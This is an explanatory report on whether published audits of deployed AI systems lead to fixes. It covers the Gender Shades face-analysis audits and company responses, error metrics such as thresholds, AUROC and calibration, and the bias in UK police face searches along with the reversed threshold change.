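# Do published findings of flaws in deployed AI systems lead to fixes?

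## What counts as a published flaw, and what counts as a fix

Hospitals use AI systems to predict which patients are about to become seriously ill. Police forces use them to match faces against databases of photographs, and courts and prisons use them to estimate who will commit another crime. For about a decade, university researchers and journalists have tested systems like these from the outside and published the errors they found. Some of the errors were large. In 2018, for example, the Gender Shades study reported that two commercial face-analysis products misjudged the gender of about one in three darker-skinned women. People have looked much less often at what happened to such products afterwards.

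A published finding leads to a fix in use only if the company that makes the system accepts the finding and pays for the work, and the hospital or police force that uses the system then adopts the new version. Both may have reasons to do nothing, such as cost, legal exposure or an honest belief that the critics ran the wrong test. But publication can still push them to act, because bad publicity can reduce a company's sales and attract regulators' attention. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, reviewed 341 academic papers on auditing from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, campaigners, governments and firms. They concluded that concrete results such as recalls, redesigns and bans are "fairly uncommon". They also found that the effect of an academic audit is often unclear when it is published, so some of the apparent failures may be cases that nobody followed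 up.

### Flaws, audits and the people involved

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow a system to violate a policy, written or unwritten, on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw can therefore exist before it has hurt anyone, and the paper uses "incident" for an event that has already done harm or broken a policy. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) defines a flaw more narrowly, as unexpected behaviour that falls outside the intent and scope of the model's design. Under that definition, a tool that works as designed but treats people badly arguably has no flaw. The broader definition fits the best-known disputes better, since several of them are about whether a system that works as designed is acceptable.

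An external audit is a test of a system by people who neither built it nor sell it. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, adds that the test must be empirical, with well-defined outcome measures, and that the system must be in commercial or public use. These criteria exclude opinion pieces and experiments on toy models. Birhane and colleagues count an auditor as external only if it has no contract with the target. A hospital that buys a prediction model and tests it on its own patients is a borderline case because it has a contract with the maker. It still makes sense to count its test as external, since the hospital has no product to defend. A re-audit repeats an earlier external audit to see whether the flaw is still there.

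The vendor is the company or agency that makes and supplies the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it on people. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines almost the same two roles, calling them "provider" and "deployer". Sometimes one body is both, as when a government agency builds a tool for its own staff.

Even getting a finding to the vendor can be hard. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Many researchers did not know which reporting channels existed or which one applied to their finding. Organisations that received reports did not by default pass them on to others with the same problem.

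### From finding to fix

Software security has dealt with a similar problem for decades, and its specialists learned to keep apart several events that news reports tend to run together. CERT/CC's *CVD Case State Model Introduction*, from a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software vulnerabilities, has separate entries for whether the vendor knows of the problem, whether a fix is ready, whether deployers have installed it, and whether the public knows. For AI audits it is worth adding independent confirmation and legal compulsion, which gives five stages:

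1. The vendor acknowledges the flaw.
2. The vendor changes the product.
3. Deployers install the change.
4. Independent testers confirm that the flaw has gone or shrunk.
5. A rule requires the change, so that it no longer depends on goodwill.

Acknowledging a flaw takes little effort, and a company can do it in private. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) describes how users of the video-call service Zoom complained that its virtual backgrounds worked worse for people with darker skin. Zoom replied only after one complaint went viral, and then invited the user who had posted it to a private call. That user came away believing that the company was serious, but the public could not know what it had promised.

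The gap between the second and third stages depends on how customers get the software. If the vendor runs the system on its own servers, a change can reach every customer at once. If each customer runs its own copy, each has to learn of the new version and install it, so CERT/CC now treats installation as a separate fact about each deployer. Epic, an American vendor of hospital software, released an overhauled sepsis model after outside tests found flaws in the first one, which several hundred hospitals had used. That release alone does not show which version any given hospital is running. Only a change in the system that people are actually subject to counts as a fix, so a fix begins at the third stage.

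Independent confirmation is also limited, because testers usually recheck only what they tested before. A vendor can therefore do very well in a re-audit without improving on a related task. *Saving Face* (2020) reports that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps between demographic groups on gender classification, the task on which outsiders had publicly audited them.

The stages can happen out of order. A regulator may act before the vendor has admitted anything, and vendors sometimes change a product without announcing it, which security people call a silent fix.

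Withdrawal should be counted separately from fixes. Johnson and colleagues call a decision to stop developing or using a system because of the harm it does or might do "abandonment", and they contrast it with repair, which keeps the system going. One of their examples is an algorithm that Arkansas used to set the hours of home care for disabled people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. The state gave it up about three years later, after a court had invalidated it. Withdrawal stops a system from doing further harm where it was in use, but the replacement may be no better. Some critics still want surveillance tools withdrawn rather than fixed, because they think greater accuracy would make the tools worse.

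A system can also be only partly abandoned. Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against algorithms and counted 24 of the systems as abandoned, but they included any system that at least one user had dropped. Their list includes the policing software PredPol, which some police departments kept. EU law distinguishes a "recall", which takes a system back from deployers or disables it, from a "withdrawal", which only stops further supply. A vendor can therefore stop supplying a system while existing copies keep running.

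### How testers measure errors

Most of the disputes depend on a few measures, which an invented example can explain. In this example, 50 of 1,000 hospital patients have a dangerous illness. A detector gives each patient a score and raises an alert when the score is above a chosen level, called the threshold.

Suppose the detector flags 30 of the 50 ill patients and 95 of the 950 healthy ones. Its sensitivity, the share of ill patients it flags, is 60%, and its false positive rate, the share of healthy patients it flags, is 10%. Staff receive 125 alerts, but only 30 are correct, so the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who are ill, is 24%.

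The figure is low mostly because the illness is rare. If 200 of the 1,000 patients were ill, the same sensitivity and false positive rate would give 120 correct alerts and 80 false ones, so 60% of alerts would be right. A vendor and an auditor can therefore correctly report very different positive predictive values for the same model because they tested it on different populations.

Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. With the original 50 ill patients, the figures might look like this:

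| Threshold | Ill patients flagged | Ill patients missed | Healthy patients flagged | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 20 | 30 | 38 | 34% |
| Original | 30 | 20 | 95 | 24% |
| Lower | 40 | 10 | 190 | 17% |

All three rows use the same model. A vendor or hospital that raises the threshold can truthfully announce that false alarms have fallen by more than half, even though the software is no better at telling ill people from healthy ones and now misses ten more ill people. Any claim of a fix based on one of these columns needs to be checked against the others.

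The best row depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which statistics alone cannot determine. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often use a threshold of 10% to decide on more extensive surgery, which means accepting up to nine such operations on women with benign tumours for each one on a woman with cancer. In a group of 894 women, ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 who had cancer and 164 of the 460 who did not. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%.

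To compare models without choosing a threshold, researchers often use the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a model scores a random true case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. To calculate it, they plot sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold and measure the area under the curve. Joining the three rows of the table with straight lines gives about 0.83. Only 24% of the same detector's alerts were correct at the original threshold, so a vendor who quotes the respectable-looking 0.83 and a critic who quotes the 24% may both be right. Van Calster and colleagues warn that there is no AUROC above which a model counts as useful.

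The AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not show whether the predicted risks are all too high or too low. Errors of that kind are failures of calibration, which is the agreement between predicted risk and how often the event occurs. If a detector gives 100 patients a risk of about 10%, about ten of them should be ill, and if only five are, the predicted risk was twice what it should have been. ADNEX had a very good AUROC of 0.91 in the group of 894, yet there were 23% more cancers than it predicted. Statisticians can often correct this by rescaling the predictions, but the standard method does not change the ranking, so it cannot fix a model that ranks patients badly.

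The ADNEX figures come from an external validation, which tests a model on people whose data the developers didn't use to build it. The developers used patients from 1999 to 2012, and the 894 women joined the later study between 2015 and 2019. Many published findings about hospital software come from external validations.

### Which findings become known, and what caused the repair

The famous cases are an unrepresentative sample of flaws, and even of published flaws, partly because some systems are easier to study than others. Anyone can type queries into a search engine and record the results, but most outsiders can't access a model that runs inside a hospital or a welfare office. Of the 62 audits that Bandy collected, 25 concerned search and 12 concerned advertising. Studies that led to a recall or a lawsuit also get retold, while those that a vendor ignored mostly do not. Johnson and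 colleagues chose among similar cases partly by how much public documentation they could find, which is reasonable for reconstructing events but means that 24 out of 40 can't be read as a success rate. My guess is that well-known cases overstate how often findings lead to repair, though silent fixes, whose number nobody knows, have the opposite effect.

It is also hard to tell whether a paper caused a fix, because the work may already have been under way. When Gender Shades came out in February 2018, IBM, one of the companies it named, already had a new face-analysis model to show. Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of IBM's Watson system, said in the MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems* that the company had been working on the model for roughly eight to nine months and that it was not specifically a response to the paper. That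 would put the start around the middle of 2017. Puri also said that IBM had taken up the paper's questions directly and tested the new model on the paper's benchmark, so the study may well have shaped the work without starting it. Companies have an interest in how they tell such stories, since they may want credit for listening or may not want to admit that outsiders found the problem first.

It is also hard to tell why organisations withdraw a system. Few of those in Johnson and colleagues' cases explained their decision publicly, and the researchers suspect that pressure from shareholders or poor financial prospects sometimes contributed. Dates can rule out a finding as the cause of a change if the change began before the vendor heard of it. Comparing products that outsiders audited with similar products that nobody audited is more informative. If only the audited products improve, a general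 advance in the technology is a less likely explanation, although the vendors may have differed in other ways from the start.

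## Face analysis products from IBM, Microsoft, Face++ and Amazon

One outside audit with unusually good before-and-after measurements tested software that labels the person in a photograph as male or female. In 2017 IBM, Microsoft and others sold this as a feature of larger face-analysis services. A customer's programmer could send in a photograph over the internet and get back a gender label, often with other details such as an estimated age. This task differs from face recognition, which is meant to identify whose face it is, and much of the later dispute was about how far errors in one task are evidence of errors in the other.

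### What Gender Shades measured

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested the face analysis services of Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a brand of the Chinese company Megvii, in April and May 2017. About 80% of the people in one existing set of test photographs and 86% in another were lighter-skinned, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and the countries' populations are near opposite ends of the range of human skin colour.

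Three people, including the two authors, labelled the portraits, and a dermatologist settled the skin types. The labels followed the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six skin types and which dermatologists use to judge skin cancer risk. The study's "lighter" group was the three lightest types, and its "darker" group was the other three. The labellers took gender from names, titles such as Mr and Ms, and appearance. The test therefore measured agreement with perceived gender and, like the products, allowed only two genders. About 270 of the 1,270 portraits were of darker-skinned women.

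These are the shares of each group that the products got wrong in 2017:

| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

In *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*, her written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Buolamwini (2019) gives error rates as high as 47% for women with some of the darker skin types, close to the 50% expected from tossing a coin. The products' overall accuracy was between 88% and 94%, so a customer who saw only that figure would have had little reason to worry.

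Photo quality was another possible explanation, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking only at South Africa, whose parliament had good portraits and members of every skin type. Microsoft's product made no mistakes there on men or lighter-skinned women, but it misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women. The group included fewer than 30 lighter-skinned women, so their perfect score is weak evidence, but the overall pattern was the same for all three products.

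Dark skin alone cannot explain the errors either. Face++ misclassified a third of darker-skinned women but almost no darker-skinned men, so it evidently labelled many dark faces as male whatever the person's gender. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that the training photographs may have lacked certain face shapes, or certain ways of looking feminine, that often go with darker skin. They could not check, because none of the companies disclosed its training data.

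Gebru was working at Microsoft Research when the paper came out, so the audit was not entirely external. This probably had little effect on the numbers, since IBM and Microsoft later got similar results by following the published method.

### Private notice and the companies' replies

The researchers sent the paper, with the company names removed, to Microsoft, IBM and Megvii on 19 December 2017. The *New York Times* reported the results and named the companies on 9 February 2018. This gave the companies about seven weeks' notice before the results became public, a practice borrowed from software security.

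IBM responded first, releasing a new version 66 days after the notice, just before the researchers presented the paper at a conference on 24 February. It rebuilt a set of parliamentary portraits, tested the new model on them and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women.

Microsoft announced its new version on 26 June 2018. It said the new version cut errors on people with darker skin by up to 20 times and errors on women by nine times. Microsoft also said that artificial intelligence is only as good as its training data, and that this data needs to cover a range of skin tones, hairstyles, jewellery and eyewear. Both IBM and Microsoft named Gender Shades when they announced their updates.

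Megvii released a new version of Face++ one day after Microsoft released its update. Megvii made little or no public response in English, although it may have said more in Chinese. In terms of the stages set out earlier, Megvii appears to have changed the product without acknowledging the flaw.

### The re-audit of August 2018

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the same portraits through the services again on 21 August 2018. Until then, the researchers had not shared the portraits publicly or with any company. They also tested two products that Gender Shades had not covered. They chose Amazon's Rekognition because Amazon was promoting it to police, and the product of Kairos, a small face-recognition company, because its founder had responded publicly to the first study.

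| Product | Everyone, 2017 | Everyone, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | no test | 8.7% | no test | 31.4% |
| Kairos | no test | 6.6% | no test | 22.5% |

Microsoft's product went from misclassifying about 56 darker-skinned women to about four, a fourteenfold drop that roughly matches the improvement the company announced. Errors on men stayed very low or fell, so Microsoft had probably improved the software and not just moved the threshold between male and female.

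IBM's improvement was much smaller. Its product still misclassified about 17% of darker-skinned women, five times the 3.46% the company had reported. The difference arose largely because IBM had counted only answers in which the software was at least 99% confident, while Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer. Gender Shades had already found that IBM's earlier software was least confident about darker-skinned women, so a 99% threshold would probably have excluded many of the hard cases in that group. A customer who needs a label for every photograph would see an error rate for darker-skinned women closer to 17% than to 3.46%.

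All three repaired products still did worst on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini told Congress that even a gap of a few percentage points affects many people if a company applies the software to millions of faces.

### Did naming the companies cause the repair?

The main evidence that being named in Gender Shades made a difference is the comparison with Amazon and Kairos, which it had not named. Their error rates for darker-skinned women were 31.37% and 22.50%. The named companies all had far lower rates than Amazon, and even IBM, the worst of them, did better than Kairos. But nobody had tested Amazon's or Kairos's product on these portraits in 2017, so in principle both could have improved just as fast from a worse start. In that case, the naming made no difference.

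Amazon is unlikely to have improved as much as the three named companies. IBM improved the least of the three, and it cut its error rate on darker-skinned women by 17.7 percentage points, or about half. To match the drop in points, Amazon's product would have had to start with an error rate of about 49%, roughly the same as random guessing. To halve its errors, it would have had to start above 60%, which is worse than guessing. Kairos would have had to start at 40% or more, higher than any of the three named companies, which is possible, but there is no particular reason to believe it.

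It is therefore fairly safe to say that the named products improved faster than Amazon's. It is less certain that they did so because they were named. Buolamwini and Gebru had picked Microsoft and IBM partly for their large investments in AI and their market share, and such companies might have improved quickly anyway. Amazon is at least similar to them in size, but Kairos is a weak comparison because it is much smaller and had followed the first study closely. Kairos took the criticism seriously in public and still had a high error rate six months later, but that may only mean that a small company needs longer.

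The evidence that the study led to fixes also differs by company. IBM's chief architect said the company had begun its new model months before the private notice. The evidence is stronger for Microsoft, which released its update six months after the notice and cited the study in its announcement. For Megvii, the only evidence is the timing. Its release came one day after Microsoft's, which could mean that the rivals were watching each other or could be a coincidence.

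### Amazon's objections

Buolamwini had emailed Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, about the problem in the summer of 2018, according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019). The re-audit became public on 24 January 2019, along with Natasha Singer's *New York Times* article *Amazon is pushing facial technology that a study says could be biased*, which related the result to Amazon's sales to police departments and federal agencies.

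Matt Wood, the general manager of artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, replied the next day in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, calling both the paper and the article misleading. He argued that Raji and Buolamwini had used facial analysis to judge facial recognition, although the two features rely on different technology and training data. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, agreed with Amazon on this point in its *Note to Press* (2019) and complained that nearly all the press coverage had confused the two.

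Amazon was right that an error rate for guessing gender is not an error rate for matching suspects, and headlines that treated the two as the same were wrong. But this does not refute the finding, because Amazon sold gender classification as a feature and it misclassified almost a third of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini answered that any system that analyses faces needs checking for bias, and that police can use a gender label to narrow a search. Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition* describes a letter in which 26 researchers argued, more carefully, that bias in one system is a reason for concern about the other. The signers included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at AWS. Some others worked for Google, Facebook and Microsoft, which compete with Amazon.

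Wood also objected that the researchers had not stated a confidence threshold, and said Amazon told police to use 99%. Raji and Buolamwini had used whichever label the software rated most likely, as in the first audit. IBM's two error rates show how much this choice can matter. But a recommended threshold protects people only if customers apply it, and one of Amazon's best-known police customers did not. A spokesperson for the Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon told the news site Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold," according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. The office added that it used matches only as leads and that officers made the decisions.

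Amazon ran its own test on more than 12,000 photographs, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. The company did not publish the photographs or a breakdown of the results, which made the claim hard to check. The 26 researchers also objected that ethnicity is a poor stand-in for skin type, because skin type can vary widely within an ethnic group. Wood reported a second test, of face recognition, in which Rekognition produced no false matches at the 99% threshold against a set of a million images. That result is incomplete without the number of true matches Rekognition missed at the same threshold.

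Wood said that Amazon could not reproduce the study and that the researchers had not accepted its offers to work together. The 26 researchers replied that the portraits were available under licence, and that companies that could not license them had got comparable results by following the paper's instructions.

Amazon's strongest point was that Raji and Buolamwini had tested an earlier version of Rekognition. They ran their test in August 2018, and Amazon released what it called significant improvements that November, two months before publication. The 31.37% error rate may well have been out of date by then. Buolamwini answered that some customers keep using old versions, and asked how many had moved to the new one.

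In the spring of 2019 the 26 researchers called on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police, because the laws and safeguards the company said it wanted did not exist. They called Amazon's response to the study "disappointing", according to BloombergQuint's *Amazon Schooled on AI Facial Technology By Turing Award Winner*. Amazon kept selling it to police for more than a year.

### General improvement, or improvement on the test?

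A company that knows which test it will face can prepare for it. The portraits were private, but the paper explained how to assemble them, and IBM made its own version. The portraits were also easy to analyze because they were well lit and showed people facing the camera with neutral or smiling expressions. A product could do well on them but badly on snapshots or security footage.

*Saving Face* offers a partial check. In October 2019 it tested products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a company that no earlier audit had covered, on photographs of 80 celebrities divided equally by gender and skin type. Microsoft labelled gender correctly in 99.94% of cases and Amazon in 99.75%. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.50 for Amazon. Clarifai was 86% accurate overall with a gap of 19.10 points, and darker-skinned women were again the group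 labelled least accurately.

So the improvement in gender classification extended to other faces. But these were famous people, and Microsoft's engineers may have trained the product on pictures of some of them. The company had published a dataset with about 100,000 celebrity names.

Amazon lagged behind in August 2018, but 14 months later its gap had almost vanished, while Clarifai, which had not been named, still had a large one. This may not be a second case of public naming leading to a fix, because Amazon's big update came in November 2018, after Buolamwini's private email and before the public naming. If that update produced most of the improvement, publication of the re-audit did not cause it, though the private notice and the general controversy over Rekognition might have. Clarifai, like Kairos before it, also had no earlier measurement to compare against.

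The two audited companies did much worse on other tasks. When the products estimated age, counting any estimate within eight years as correct, accuracy for darker-skinned women was about 29 points below that of the best group at both Microsoft and Amazon. Clarifai's gap was 11 points, although its estimates were poor for everybody. *Saving Face* suggests that audits may push companies to close gaps only on the tasks that auditors have publicly tested. The numbers fit that explanation but don't establish it. Age is harder to guess than gender, all three products did worst on it, and nobody knows whether the gap was larger in 2017. Microsoft and Amazon also had fairly small gaps on some tasks that these audits hadn't covered. Amazon's gap in detecting faces, for instance, was 0.75 points.

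Later audits tested other populations and other features. Neither the parliamentary portraits nor the celebrity photographs were designed to test accuracy in Asia, and Parsheera and Jain (2023) tested four commercial products on Indian faces because they thought companies were claiming accuracy without evaluating it in context. Lauren Rhue of the University of Maryland examined emotion recognition in three commercial services and found significant racial bias, according to Biometric Update's *Facial analysis still biased, press still confusing it with facial recognition*. These studies do not negate the repair of gender classification, but they suggest that it was limited to that feature, as do the federal tests of face matching covered in the next section.

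### Limits on police sales, and the end of gender guessing

The companies' biggest concessions came in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM said it was leaving the market for general-purpose face recognition and shut down the service the auditors had tested. Amazon said it would stop police from using Rekognition for at least a year. Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to American police until Congress passed a law on it.

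The audits contributed to this, though probably indirectly, and they seem very unlikely to have been enough on their own. Amazon shareholders had cited Gender Shades when they asked the company to stop selling the technology to police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, had cited it in letters to federal agencies. Those appeals produced no halt in 2018 or 2019. Three large companies then changed course within days of each other at the height of the protests. The research had given critics a documented reason to distrust the technology, and the protests made selling it to police embarrassing.

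These limits restricted who could buy face matching but did not change the accuracy of any product, which was what the auditors had measured. Police could still buy from other suppliers. The limits have lasted, with qualifications. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in May 2021, but the pause covers criminal investigations and makes an exception for finding missing people. In 2023 IBM took a contract for a British government biometrics system that includes face matching, and said this was consistent with its promise because the system was not general-purpose.

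Microsoft later removed the feature that Gender Shades had criticised. In June 2022 it announced that its face service would no longer infer gender, age or emotional state, because customers could use such labels to stereotype people or unfairly deny them services. New customers lost access at once and existing ones a year later. The re-audits suggest that Microsoft's gender classifier was very accurate by then, but the company objected to the task itself. *Saving Face* had made a similar argument two years earlier, that even an accurate classifier with two categories leaves out non-binary people and can harm transgender people.

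In 2025, Amazon's Rekognition still returned a gender label, though its documentation warned against using the label to make decisions about people. Face++ also still offered the feature. Megvii, which makes Face++, had made no promise about police sales in 2020. The American government had put the company on an export blacklist in 2019, but the reason was the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, not its error rates. Because IBM closed its service, outside testers can no longer find out whether its error rate for darker-skinned women ever fell below the 17% measured in August 2018.

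## Face searches by police in Britain and the United States

Police mostly use face recognition to identify an unknown person in a photograph. Software compares the picture, which might come from a shop's security camera, with photographs of people the police can already name. British police call this retrospective facial recognition, because it happens after the event. In 2024 British officials learned that their national search system produced far more false matches for some groups than for others. They had a working remedy within weeks, but police forces complained about it and got it reversed.

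### How a face search goes wrong

Gender Shades tested gender classification, which has only two possible answers. A face search has a possible answer for every person in the database, and often the right answer is that the suspect isn't there. The software turns each face into a list of numbers and scores how similar the suspect's list is to that of each stored photograph. It then shows the officer the highest-scoring faces, usually only those above a threshold.

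If the suspect is in the database, the software can leave that person out of the results. If the suspect is not in the database, every face it returns is the wrong person, however high the score. Unlike an error in gender classification, a false match does not harm the person in the photograph being checked, but it may bring suspicion on a stranger whose picture is in the database.

Large databases make false matches more likely. Suppose that photographs of two different people have one chance in ten million of scoring above the threshold. A search of 19 million photographs, about the number in Britain's Police National Database, would then return about two strangers on average. If the police lowered the threshold until the chance was one in a million, the average would rise to 19 strangers. They would also find some suspects whom the higher threshold had missed, because a blurred or badly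 lit picture of the right person often gets a middling score.

### The American government's tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known tests of face matching. In December 2019 it reported on 189 algorithms from 99 developers, tested on more than 18 million photographs. False match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of ten or even a hundred. *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026), published by CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, gives the same range. On photographs from many countries, false match rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. They were generally higher for women than for men. The rate of failure to match two photographs of the same person varied much less between groups.

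The gaps were avoidable. Several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false match rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that the choice of training photographs matters. A few of the most accurate search algorithms had no measurable gap in false matches, so a government buying police software after 2019 could have looked for one of those.

More recent results show that a system can lead the accuracy rankings and still have large gaps between demographic groups. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) cites a Federation of American Scientists finding about the system that ranked first in March 2025. Its false match rate for women from West Africa who were older than 65 was 358 times its rate for men from Eastern Europe between the ages of 35 and 50. These groups appear to be the ones NIST uses in its continuing tests. The ratio compares two extremes among many groups and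 can be very large even when both rates are tiny, so it is a poor guide to how many errors a police force would see, which depends heavily on the threshold.

### What Britain's laboratory measured

The Police National Database lets forces across the United Kingdom share records. It went live in 2011, and the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, added face searching in 2013, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests described below. Officers can search about 19 million custody photographs, which police take of people they detain. The Home Office buys the software from Cognitec, a German company, and supplies the system to the forces, so in practice it is their vendor. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, put the number of retrospective searches in 2024 at 252,798.

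The Home Office upgraded the police face-search algorithm in 2021, and tests the following year gave officials an early warning of bias. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the *Guardian*, reported that the new version returned seven times as many correct matches, but gave more false matches for women than for men and varied in performance between racial groups.

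The Home Office then commissioned a fuller test from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. The laboratory neither built nor sells the software, though it had a contract with the Home Office, which supplies it. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the test's design and results.

The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and teenage police cadets), which the Metropolitan Police had collected in 2022 to test another company's product. It added one picture of each volunteer to about 180,000 real custody photographs, roughly 30,000 for each combination of sex and ethnic group (Asian, Black or White). "Asian" here mostly means people of Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi background. The laboratory then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose pictures were in the database and 3,914 for volunteers whose pictures it had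 left out.

With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, so it is very good at finding people who are in the database, at least from clear photographs. The problem was with searches for people who weren't in it. In the table below, the "true matches" column gives the share of searches that found a person who was in the database. The columns to its right give the share of searches that returned a wrong face when the person was absent.

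| Threshold | True matches | False, all | Asian women | Asian men | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
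| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for white women. The "almost 100 times" in Wilding and Boffey's article comes from these two rates. The white women's rate probably comes from a single false match in about 800 searches, so the ratio is imprecise, but the gap between Black and white people is far too large to be chance. The rate was also lower for people aged 42 and over, at 0.1%, than for the younger groups, at 2.2% to 5.2%.

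The ratio is also a bad guide to which threshold is fairest. At 0.70 the false match rate for Black women was only about five times the rate for white women, but nearly three quarters of searches for a Black woman who was not in the database returned someone else. The ratio shrinks as the threshold falls because false matches become common for everyone.

Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed every false match in the test but introduced a smaller inequality in missed matches. The software then found 98% of the Asian volunteers in the database, 91% of the white ones and 87% of the Black ones. When the software misses someone, the police lose a lead, but the error does not put an innocent person under suspicion.

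The laboratory also estimated who would appear in the results if the people in the search photographs had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as people under arrest. Black women were about 1% of arrests in the figures it used, but they would make up 9% of the strangers at the top of the list at the 0.70 threshold. White men would be the largest group, at 29%, because police arrest so many of them. The laboratory concluded that the choice of whom to search for can affect the balance of the results more than bias in the algorithm does.

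These percentages don't predict what happens in real police work. The test photographs were mostly sharp and well framed, while police often have a blurred still from a security camera. The real database is also about a hundred times larger than the test database, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike.

### The higher threshold and its reversal

According to documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered an increase in the threshold. This fully counts as a fix because it changed the system in use. It required no new software or help from Cognitec, and according to the council's own documents, it "significantly reduces the impact of bias" by race, age and sex.

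The change also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that a once effective tactic now gave them little, and the council reversed the change the following month. Ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024, according to a Home Office minister's written answer to Parliament (Hanson, 2025, *Biometrics*).

In 42 of every 100 searches, an officer who would previously have had at least one face to follow up now had none. But the 56% and 14% include searches that returned only wrong candidates, so they don't show how many useful leads the forces lost. In the laboratory's test, even raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only about 8% of the true matches. If real searches gave similar results, most of the lost leads were false. However, the photographs in real searches are often much worse than those in the test, and a poor image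 of the right person would be among the first to fall below a higher threshold. The police could have followed up a sample of the lost leads to find out how many were useful, which would have been a much better basis for the decision than complaints about how many were lost.

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, asked whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases". The test results suggest that it can be useful without them when photographs are clear, but the question remains open for poor photographs. At a threshold of 0.85, the software still found 97.4% of the people who were in the database, and its false match rates were too low for the laboratory to establish any difference between groups.

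The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the journalists which threshold was in use after the reversal. But the Home Office did say that, at the setting police used, the software returned a match in over 99% of searches for people who were in the database. In the laboratory's tests, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower. Police were therefore probably using a setting at which the laboratory had measured false matches in about 10% or more of searches for Black women who were not in the database. In public, the Home Office said the algorithm was more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances".

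### Publication and the official defence

The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025, and the Home Office published a revised version on 4 December 2025, more than a year after police chiefs had learned of the problem. Meanwhile, in the spring of 2025, the police inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to search available databases before closing any investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

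The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the bias only the week before publication. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. Hanson's answer that the department briefed the ICO before publication is accurate but doesn't address the ICO's complaint about the preceding year.

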